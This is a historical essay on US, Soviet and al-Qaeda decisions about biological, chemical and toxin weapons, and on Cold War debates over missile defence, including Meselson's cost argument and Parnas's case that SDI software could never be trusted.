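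This was only part of the case his officials had made in private. They had also said that the weapons were too slow for retaliation, and that the country had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The second point would have been hard to make in a speech about reducing the terror of war. Because of this omission, foreign governments heard that biological weapons were terrible and hard to control, but much less about why an army might not want them. A written statement issued the same day referred to "these rational restraints" without explaining the military reasoning behind them.

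Outsiders could not easily confirm that the United States had kept its word. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, in which Kissinger set out the formal terms, allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. Wright points out that this made an experiment's legality depend on the researcher's motive. At a meeting in January 1970, Kissinger asked whether a rival could tell a purely defensive programme from a full one, and Vannoy said this would require fairly full inspection. Some changes were easier to see. In July 1970 Laird planned to cut annual spending on biological research from about $20 million to $10 million, and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff production facility to the health department. Soviet officials continued to suspect that the weapons programme had survived.

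### A poor man's atomic bomb

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose studies on biological weapons had reached Kissinger, objected to the weapons for a different reason. He was already well known for showing how DNA copies itself when the government's new arms control agency hired him as a summer consultant in 1963. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Statecraft at 94, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, where a colonel told him that germ weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones.

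Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was what was wrong with them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it gained from keeping strategic weapons expensive. He compared a cheap strategic weapon to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece. By developing such a weapon, the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it and give up an advantage it had paid heavily for.

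Others shared Meselson's idea. Wright quotes an observer who wrote in 1964 that great powers benefit if they "keep war very expensive". Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, told a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power by making nuclear and conventional forces less of an advantage. People have often called both chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". The argument resembles Lord St Vincent's complaint about Robert Fulton's underwater weapons.

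It is also weak in the same way, because an American decision to stop could not prevent anyone else from starting. Meselson answers that the first step towards a biological weapon is deciding to have one. A government might be less likely to decide that if the richest military power had publicly said it did not want such weapons and American laboratories were no longer improving them. This is plausible but hard to prove, and a poor country's leaders might instead conclude that a weapon the United States feared was worth having.

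Meselson had unusually good access to the White House. He and Kissinger had eaten lunch in the same Harvard building and attended the same monthly seminar on arms control. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. One of them, a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, circulated privately in September 1969, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Meselson also lobbied congressional staff, who were easier to meet than members of Congress. His memory is not perfect (he recalls Ronald Reagan proposing a missile defence treaty in the 1960s), so the outline of his account is more reliable than its details.

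Wright thinks the argument about cheap weapons may have been decisive. The records of the review support this only modestly. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But he did not include the point among the reasons he gave Nixon for ending the programme, and nobody raised it at the November meeting. Kissinger may have found it persuasive and kept it to himself, or thought it too obvious to write down. It seems more likely that it made him receptive to ending the programme, which he then argued for in terms of retaliation and nuclear deterrence.

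Meselson's argument assumes that biological weapons work, since it would not matter how cheap they were if they were useless. Even the officials who doubted their military value thought they were dangerous. Vannoy told the October meeting that they would be highly effective against civilians, and an official from the government's information agency said that experiments in the United States had pointed to the same danger. Army researchers had rehearsed attacks on American cities with stand-in agents, including in the New York subway and at a Washington airport.

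The officials had established that biological weapons did little for the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, wanted a means of quick retaliation, and had a policy of not using biological weapons first. A government without nuclear weapons might value biological weapons more, and so might a group that planned to strike first and could wait for the results. The review's reasoning therefore gave other governments less cause for restraint than Nixon's announcement might suggest. It also rested on the biology of 1969, and later advances, including AI, could change its conclusion.

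### Chemical weapons and toxins

The same officials reviewed chemical weapons at the same time and decided to keep them. Some argued that nuclear weapons made chemical weapons unnecessary too. In October, Kissinger called it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. When he asked Vannoy what an adequate stock would be, Vannoy said eight tons per division per day, to destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces. Kissinger seems to have found this excessive, and wanted a study of what retaliation required.

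Chemical weapons had a military use that biological weapons lacked. They act quickly enough to matter in a battle, and the threat of retaliation would force an attacker's troops into cumbersome protective clothing too. Wheeler told Nixon that nobody had ever started using chemical weapons against a country that had them. Vannoy said that the Joint Chiefs would fight to keep their chemical weapons. Nixon promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, extended the promise to chemical incapacitants, and kept the weapons for deterrence and retaliation. He left tear gas and herbicides outside the promise because American forces were using them in Vietnam.

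So in 1969 the outcome for both weapons matched the judgement about their usefulness, but that did not permanently settle the future of chemical weapons. Congress did not keep chemical and biological weapons as separate as Laird had hoped, and the United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who thinks the weapons had value as a deterrent, blames Congress for delaying their modernization. Reagan persuaded Congress to pay for new ones, but President George H. W. Bush cancelled the programme in anticipation of a global ban. In 1990 Bush agreed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to stop production and destroy most stocks, and in January 1993 the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite resistance in the Pentagon.

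The ban on chemical weapons had support that the biological ban lacked in 1969. The treaty provided for inspections, and American chemical companies helped design them. Meselson recalled in Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont released employees to work on the negotiations, partly because the industry wanted a better public image. Governments gave up chemical weapons together, with a way to check on one another, and did not need to conclude that the weapons were useless.

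Toxins are a harder case for the utility argument. They are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can make some of them artificially. Nixon's announcement did not mention them. Laird's officials and the Joint Chiefs wanted to treat them as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping. Critics pointed out that the Army made its toxins from bacteria, much as it made its biological weapons.

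When the review group met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger asked what toxins were good for. Vannoy described them as something between chemical and biological weapons, better than chemical weapons in some ways but less effective than biological weapons in others. Researchers knew little about them, he said, and "toxins may prove to be the best thing we have". McRae, less impressed, thought they would work best in a first strike, before troops had put on their masks, and Kissinger pointed out that the United States had renounced first use of chemical weapons. Existing stocks offered only a token military capability, so the case for toxins rested on their potential, and even the Joint Chiefs thought only one of them worth developing.

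Officials spent much of their effort on how a decision on toxins would look. Frank Shakespeare, the head of the US Information Agency, thought that making toxins in biological laboratories would undo the effect of Nixon's November statement. Kissinger leaned towards a compromise that would ban toxins made from living organisms and allow artificial ones. He said this would make the earlier decision "stand up". The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep both options. Laird would give up biological production but wanted research into making toxins chemically, which nobody yet knew how to do in quantity.

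In February 1970 Nixon went further than Kissinger's compromise and renounced toxins however they were made. Meselson had written another paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", with technical arguments and a section on the president's authority and credibility. That section quoted a Washington Post writer who, as Meselson remembers it, had asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section had mattered to the president, and added in cruder language that nobody cared about toxins anyway. This is Meselson's memory of a private remark, but it fits the minutes of the January meeting, where several officials worried about the same thing.

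Nixon seems to have settled the toxin question mainly to protect his reputation for consistency. The toxins' low military value made the decision easier, because the armed forces lost almost nothing by giving up a token stock. If the toxins had been important to a war plan, an unflattering newspaper comment probably would not have persuaded him to give them up. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had nonetheless kept a small store of toxins and other agents, apparently in violation of Nixon's orders.

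### Usefulness, politics and weak support

The utility argument does not explain why Nixon acted in 1969. Diseases had always been slow to take effect, and the United States had had nuclear weapons for more than twenty years. But public criticism had grown, and Laird gave this as his reason for wanting a review. Nixon also wanted the credit. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, which records that Nixon had Kissinger brief the staff the next day on achievements that Johnson could not have managed. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so it may not have been very important to either of them.

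Military usefulness helps explain which weapons Nixon gave up. Protesters were angrier about tear gas, herbicides and nerve gas than about germs, so if public opinion alone had driven the decision, herbicides would have been a more natural choice. Wright describes the decision as in some respects a compromise, in which the administration renounced the weapons with the least military value and kept the ones it was using in Vietnam.

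Doubts about usefulness also made the decision easy to carry out. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* describes Nixon and Kissinger as "sometimes reluctant proponents of arms control" who mostly accepted proposals that officials had already agreed on. Only the Joint Chiefs held out on biological weapons, and they had a small programme to defend and a weak account of how they would use the weapons. The laboratories that might have given them a better account took no part in the discussions. The weapon's low value was probably one reason it lacked powerful supporters, so it is hard to separate the two.

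Another concern also favored giving up the weapons, although it was more about the future than about the existing arsenal. Fred Iklé, who later ran the arms control agency, told the Senate that without a ban, advances in biology might cause alarm because people could use them for weapons, and that this might lead to secrecy in a field that ought to be open. Wright suggests that such worries among scientists may have influenced the decision, but they hardly appear in the minutes of the 1969 meetings.

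Nixon would probably have left the small, obscure biological weapons programme alone if there had been no protests. Doubts about its usefulness also made the decision easier, because otherwise he would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs on a weapon they badly wanted, and he chose not to overrule them on chemical weapons that same month.

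## The Soviet Union and al-Qaeda draw the opposite conclusion, 1970–2001

Within three years of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, most of the major powers had a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed it while expanding what became the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Some Soviet officials doubted the weapons' usefulness for much the same reasons as the Americans had, but they lost the argument.

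### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Britain had proposed the treaty, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, when it began working out the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

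This was easier for Washington to accept because the United States had already renounced its weapons and was destroying them, a decision it considered worthwhile whether or not the Soviets complied. The renunciation also left American negotiators with less leverage, because they could no longer threaten to keep the weapons unless Moscow admitted inspectors.

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928, although Moscow liked to present such weapons as something only capitalist countries had. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. The Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). Moscow probably resisted inspection in the 1970s because inspectors would have found a weapons programme that was about to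 get much bigger, but the Soviet records from those years are still secret.

### The programme after 1972

According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but reported to the military. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that were ready to start production if a major war seemed likely.

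Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 until 1992, when he left for the United States. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees, and that Biopreparat had over half of the Soviet programme's staff and facilities. By comparison, about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs when Nixon closed the American programme.

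Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger, thinks the Soviet Union used a loophole when it built the standby plants. He said in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that the convention bans making biological weapons but not building factories that could make them. The rest of the programme broke the convention, because it kept stocks of weapons and developed new ones.

### Why the sceptics lost in Moscow

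According to Zilinskas, a faction in the Soviet defence ministry argued in the late 1960s that the biological programme was ineffective and that growing Soviet nuclear forces made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. The Soviet government should have found its own officials easier to believe than any American.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov opposed the sceptics. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West in genetic engineering, and he wanted money for research. Several former colleagues said that he had no personal interest in weapons but knew that the military could pay. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov had directed the biological programme since the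 1950s and wanted to keep it, and he could use Ovchinnikov's science to answer the sceptics. They were judging the weapons of the 1960s, while he and Ovchinnikov were promising better ones and could also say that the Americans were probably working on the same thing.

Few people were in a position to object. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. The biological programme was more secret than the nuclear one, so most officials who normally compared weapons did not know about it.

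Soviet generals may also have had different wars in mind. The scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had not seen war plans but had picked up ideas from military colleagues. They thought the weapons might be for a long war after a nuclear exchange, or for a war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. The slowness that had bothered American officials would matter much less in a war that lasted months.

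This explanation has gaps. General Earle Wheeler had told Nixon that the main value of biological weapons was deterrence, and a secret programme cannot deter anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the weapons were for, even in their 2012 history of more than 900 pages. One of Meselson's guesses is that there was no clear reason. A small part of the government may have let the programme continue without review from above, as the American programme had for 15 years.

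Another possible reason is that Soviet planners disliked letting the United States lead in any kind of weapon. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, later said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union still could not concede superiority in chemical weapons. If his colleagues felt the same way about biological weapons, persuading them to give those up would have required convincing them both that the weapons were of little use and that the Americans had really stopped.

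### Soviet disbelief

Many of them apparently did not believe it. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*. Alibek and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully, and they were suspicious of the army medical unit that stayed at Fort Detrick to do defensive research. Alibek joined Biopreparat in about 1975, so he can describe what its staff believed, but he was not present when Soviet leaders approved the expansion. Philip Russell, a retired American general and physician, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek could be "more fanciful than precise" about things he knew only secondhand.

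The Soviet authorities encouraged this disbelief. Every scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about secret laboratory work had attended KGB briefings, where officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought the briefings were crude. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials must have known the truth, because Soviet intelligence never found real evidence of an American programme. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of the intelligence services knew, but may not have told those who made decisions about weapons. The disbelief was probably sincere among scientists and many officers, but less so among the most senior officials.

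Visits to American sites did not settle whether the United States had ended its biological weapons program. The Soviet health minister toured Fort Detrick in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1991 Alibek joined a delegation that inspected four American sites. At Fort Detrick a Soviet colonel tasted a suspicious grey powder and found that it was road salt. At Pine Bluff another climbed a water tower because he did not believe it was one. By then Alibek was convinced that the Americans had stopped, but the military members of the group were not, and inspecting known sites could not rule out a secret laboratory somewhere else.

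### The American deception

American agencies had given the Soviet Union a reason to doubt Nixon. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, Leitenberg writes, they also used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation had ended by the middle of the year.

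Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, drew attention to the affair. He named his article *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) after Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff also told a conference in Princeton about a double-agent operation that may have spurred Soviet work on chemical and biological weapons. The operation involved Joseph Cassidy, an American sergeant whose false information was mainly about nerve gas.

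There is little evidence that the deception affected the Central Committee's decision to approve the expansion, though it certainly happened and ended only months earlier. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, after interviewing former officials and scientists, he had concluded that it made no difference to the decision to violate the treaty. It does not appear in the Central Committee documents available to him, but those date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

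Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting a bigger programme and would probably have pursued it without the FBI's operation. The operation was still reckless, because Nixon's example could influence Soviet leaders only if they believed he was sincere, and part of his own government was telling them he was not.

### The Russian admission

The Soviet programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Other Soviet papers, in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), show the leadership debating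 how to maintain the cover-up.

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and that the programme had continued until March of that year. In September Russia promised to open its military biological facilities to American and British visitors, but talks on carrying this out failed in 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again claimed that all Soviet research had been defensive.

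The revelations helped revive interest in verification. From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol to check compliance, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Why Washington did not start again

The United States had grown suspicious long before the defections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Carter and Reagan administrations repeatedly asked Moscow for an explanation, but neither restarted the American biological weapons programme.

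Kissinger had given Nixon two main reasons: the weapons were slow, and the United States had nuclear ones. Neither reason depended on Soviet compliance. After the Soviet cheating had become public, Meselson defended Nixon's decision on similar grounds. He said that the spread of these weapons "could only harm us and we do not need them", and that the United States could hardly ask other countries to stop if it had its own programme.

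American restraint was durable because it did not depend on Soviet restraint. If the United States had promised to hold back only for as long as the Soviet Union did, a rumour of Soviet cheating might have ended the arrangement. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", so a decision to restart the American programme would have rested largely on guesswork.

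The same independence had drawbacks. Soviet leaders could cheat without risking an American biological programme in response, so Nixon's decision gave them little reason to comply. The decision also made the American government more willing to accept a treaty that did not protect other countries. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. American allies were therefore still in danger from Soviet biological weapons, even though the United States could do without its own.

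American restraint also never faced its hardest test, because the Soviet Union was falling apart by the time defectors revealed the size of its programme. If the same evidence had appeared in 1975, the military case against restarting the American programme would have been as good as before, but a president might have found it very hard to explain to Congress why the country should do nothing.

### Al-Qaeda and the warnings

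By the late 1990s American officials were speaking publicly about the damage that biological weapons could do to the United States. In November 1997 William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the danger that anthrax posed to Washington. Meselson thought such talk was unwise, and said in his PBS interview that telling the world the United States was vulnerable was in a way "advertising" to people who might wish it harm. He also said it was a myth that the United States had given up biological weapons because they were ineffective, but "a good myth", because people who believed it would have less reason to make such weapons.

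Evidence for his worry turned up in Afghanistan. After the American-led invasion of 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that had reportedly come from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. It contained a 15 April 1999 message to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who oversaw the group's biological efforts. Zawahiri wrote that these weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda had overlooked them until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worrying about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of Cohen. Al-Qaeda started a small biological programme in May 1999.

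A warning can advertise a weapon by telling people about an option they had not considered, or by making the weapon sound easier to get than it is. It also shows them what their enemy is afraid of, which is useful to a group that wants to cause fear.

In his message, Zawahiri also counted it as an advantage that people might not notice a germ attack for days, whereas Nixon's advisers had counted delay against biological weapons. Officials who tell their own generals that a weapon is too slow may therefore be describing a feature that appeals to terrorists.

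But the message does not prove that American warnings created al-Qaeda's interest. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and al-Qaeda had set up a committee on them earlier in the decade. Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear effort as another possible motive. Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and saying that the enemy feared these weapons was a good way to do it. The warnings probably helped to turn a general ambition towards biological weapons.

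The programme achieved very little. Its initial budget was $2,000 to $4,000, and Zawahiri, unhappy with the results, dismissed his first scientist in 2000. A second attempt ended when the invasion began. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and also failed with biological weapons. Officials would have given a more accurate and possibly less tempting picture if they had talked more about these difficulties and less about how easy the weapons were to make.

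Governments can't completely avoid discussing biological weapons, because they need public support to pay for vaccines and other defences. Meselson advised presenting these weapons as a threat to the whole human species instead of as a weakness of the United States. He thought threats could deter governments, and that a group fighting for its own state might hold back if using such weapons meant never getting one. For groups that wanted to wreck the community of nations, he could suggest only international criminal law.

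## Missile defence: the argument that it would not work, 1967–2026

Soviet officials did not believe Nixon when he said that the United States was giving up germ weapons. They had been just as hard to convince two years earlier, when an American defence secretary told them that defending cities against nuclear missiles was a mistake. But scientists from both countries later helped persuade the Soviet government, on two occasions, to accept the argument against missile defence.

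An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. American critics said that an attacker could overcome such a system for less than it cost to build, and they expected the attacker to do so, which would leave both countries with more weapons and neither any safer. The Pentagon was already reacting in this way. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) mentions that the United States was hurrying to deploy devices to help its missiles get past the Soviet defences. The task force nevertheless thought that the United States needed an ABM system too.

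### Glassboro

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson had put off full development of an American anti-ballistic missile system so that the two governments could talk first, and he brought his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain why. Over lunch McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of the trouble, and that he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

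Kosygin understood McNamara's argument about the usefulness of missile defence, but it sounded immoral to him. Earlier that year he had told British ministers that any child knew offensive weapons were cheaper, according to a record in the National Security Archive, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". According to another British record from 1967, he accepted that one side's defences stimulate the other side's offence. But he thought that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences.

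Kosygin also had practical reasons to refuse. The United States had more long-range missiles, so a freeze on defences alone would have favoured it. Johnson told him repeatedly that the talks would cover offensive weapons too, but Kosygin kept objecting that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records him saying that talk of cutting military budgets would be "academic" while the Vietnam War continued.

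In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his American counterpart in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people. McNamara had seemed inhibited, and the lunch broke up before he had finished. Dobrynin had found him much more convincing in private. He also said that opponents of an agreement raised technical points that diplomats could not dispute. Thompson, whose letter is in the National Security Archive, took these opponents to be the Soviet military.

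McNamara was losing the argument at home as well. By 2 August he had drafted a speech announcing a "thin" ABM system against China (Rostow, 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*). When he gave the speech in September, he admitted that the grounds for the decision were marginal. Time's *The ABM* repeated a joke that the system was a defence against American Republicans, and attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to the grounds he gave.

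### Why the attacker had the advantage

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, made the case against missile defence to the public in a March 1968 article for Scientific American. Specialists already knew the argument. The Pentagon's own research office had called the prospects for defending cities bleak in 1961, and *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes American scientists making the case against ABM systems to Soviet colleagues in 1964. Scientists from both sides had been having such conversations since 1957, when they began to meet at the Pugwash conferences.

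The argument has three parts. A defender of cities has to stop nearly every warhead, because one can destroy a city. The attacker can send cheap decoys along with the real warheads, and the defender has to tell them apart within minutes or shoot at everything. A defence also takes years to build in full view, so the attacker can study it and adapt after the defender has committed to a design.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker adds one warhead for $10 million and nine decoys for $2 million in all. The defender's interceptors cost $5 million each, and it fires two at every target to be reasonably sure of a hit. If the defender cannot tell the warhead from the decoys, it needs 20 interceptors, which cost $100 million, or about eight times what the attacker spent. If it can pick out the warhead, it needs only two, which cost $10 million, slightly less than the attacker spent.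 Which side spends more therefore depends mostly on whether the decoys work, and engineers cannot be certain of that without seeing the enemy's decoys.

The same reasoning is much weaker for other targets. In 1969 Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that he accepted using short-range interceptors to protect American missile silos, according to Time. A country that loses half its silos can still retaliate with the other half, so a silo defence is useful even if some missiles get through. Bethe also thought the components of the American system were well designed, but he objected to the job politicians wanted them to do.

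### The 1972 treaty

Formal arms talks began in November 1969, and in May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and banned the development and testing of ABM systems based in space. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. Each side could check on the other by satellite, since the radars were enormous and took years to build. The United States opened its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

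Persuasion may explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, writes that Soviet leaders accepted the American arguments about deterrence. Years of conversations between scientists may well have helped, by giving Soviet officials the technical answers that Dobrynin had lacked. But Moscow also had more to gain from a treaty by then. Nixon was pressing ahead with an American ABM system, which survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and American MIRVs would soon be able to overwhelm the defences around Moscow. The two governments also signed the SALT I limits on offensive missiles on the same day, which gave Soviet negotiators the link between offensive and defensive limits that Kosygin had asked for. The Soviet signature therefore does not show whether Moscow had come to think all missile defences harmful or simply wanted to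 stop the American one.

### Software that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme on destroying missiles with lasers, particle beams and other weapons, many of which would be based in space. Bethe, Garwin and two colleagues returned to the subject in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984). They thought the programme unlikely ever to protect the whole country and likely to expand the arms race.

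David Parnas, a computer scientist, raised a different objection. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft and did not oppose defence research in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that was advising the programme on computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which contains the essays he submitted with his resignation, argues that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software.

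Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If the load on a bridge increases slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test it at a few points and calculate the rest. A large program can be in a vast number of states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore rely on trial and error, releasing a program and then fixing the faults that users run into. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

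The first realistic test of missile defence software would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair the program. The designers would not know exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. The program would also have to keep working while the attack destroyed unpredictable parts of the network it ran on. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

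This is an unusual form of the claim that a weapon does not work, because Parnas had to show only that the system could not be trusted, not that it would fail. Reagan wanted to stop relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation, and no president could do that with a defence he couldn't trust. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) makes this point explicitly. A few successful demonstrations would not refute the argument. People now say something similar about AI agents that nobody can control.

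Some of Parnas's colleagues disagreed sharply. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft reply, SAILDART's *Computing for SDI* (1985), that "no law of computer science" ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. In a draft letter, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" in order to help the campaign against SDI. The panel that Parnas had left reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that engineers could test separately.

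McCarthy was right that no such law exists, and mathematical proofs can now cover much larger programs. The proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 an Australian team proved the correctness of an operating system's core, which had several thousand lines. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Parnas had pointed out that nobody could write a reliable specification for a battle against unknown weapons, and better proofs do not solve that problem.

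A more damaging reply is that Parnas was judging SDI by Reagan's goal of replacing deterrence. An untested defence could not do that, but it might still strengthen deterrence, because a Soviet general planning a first strike could not be sure that the software would fail. As officials moved towards this smaller goal, Parnas's objection carried less weight.

Parnas also described how hard it was to get such an argument accepted. He wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. Several people told him they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for some good research.

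### Nitze's cost test

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said that the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it was effective, could survive an attack on itself, and was "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that an extra unit of defence had to cost less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. Reagan adopted these criteria as official policy that spring. The defence in the invented example above fails the cost test by a factor of eight if the decoys work, and passes if they don't.

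Nobody could yet apply the test to lasers and particle beams. In April 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, reported that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it deserved serious consideration. Even then, the panel thought it would take a decade or more of research to find out whether such weapons could work.

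A secret Soviet commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had already reached a similar view. It judged that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of a Soviet official who dealt with the defence industry. The commission's members had some experience to go on, because the Soviet Union had tried to develop anti-missile lasers in the 1970s and given up in 1978.

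### How Gorbachev came to accept SDI

Velikhov and his colleagues had learned much of the case against missile defence from Americans. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the American physicist von Hippel (2013) recalls that after Reagan's speech, some puzzled Soviet scientists asked their American friends whether they had changed their minds. The two groups then worked together on studies of the new programme. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel says that the Americans had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev at the time, and learned only after he took power in March 1985 that Velikhov and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, were advising him.

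In 1985 Velikhov urged Gorbachev not to build a Soviet version of SDI, according to the historian David Hoffman's account, as summarised in Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009). The Soviet defence industry won at first, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig finds that the industry had put many of its existing projects into them, including satellites and a space station, probably to get more reliable funding. Yet in December, five months after the leadership approved the programmes, Velikhov told reporters that his country was not getting involved in any "adventures" like Star Wars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*.

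Scepticism about SDI as a shield also did not address another Soviet fear. Westwick shows that Soviet officers and diplomats worried about "space-strike weapons", their term for orbiting lasers that could hit targets on the ground almost instantly. In 1985 two analysts at an American think tank calculated that lasers powerful enough to stop missiles could also set fire to cities.

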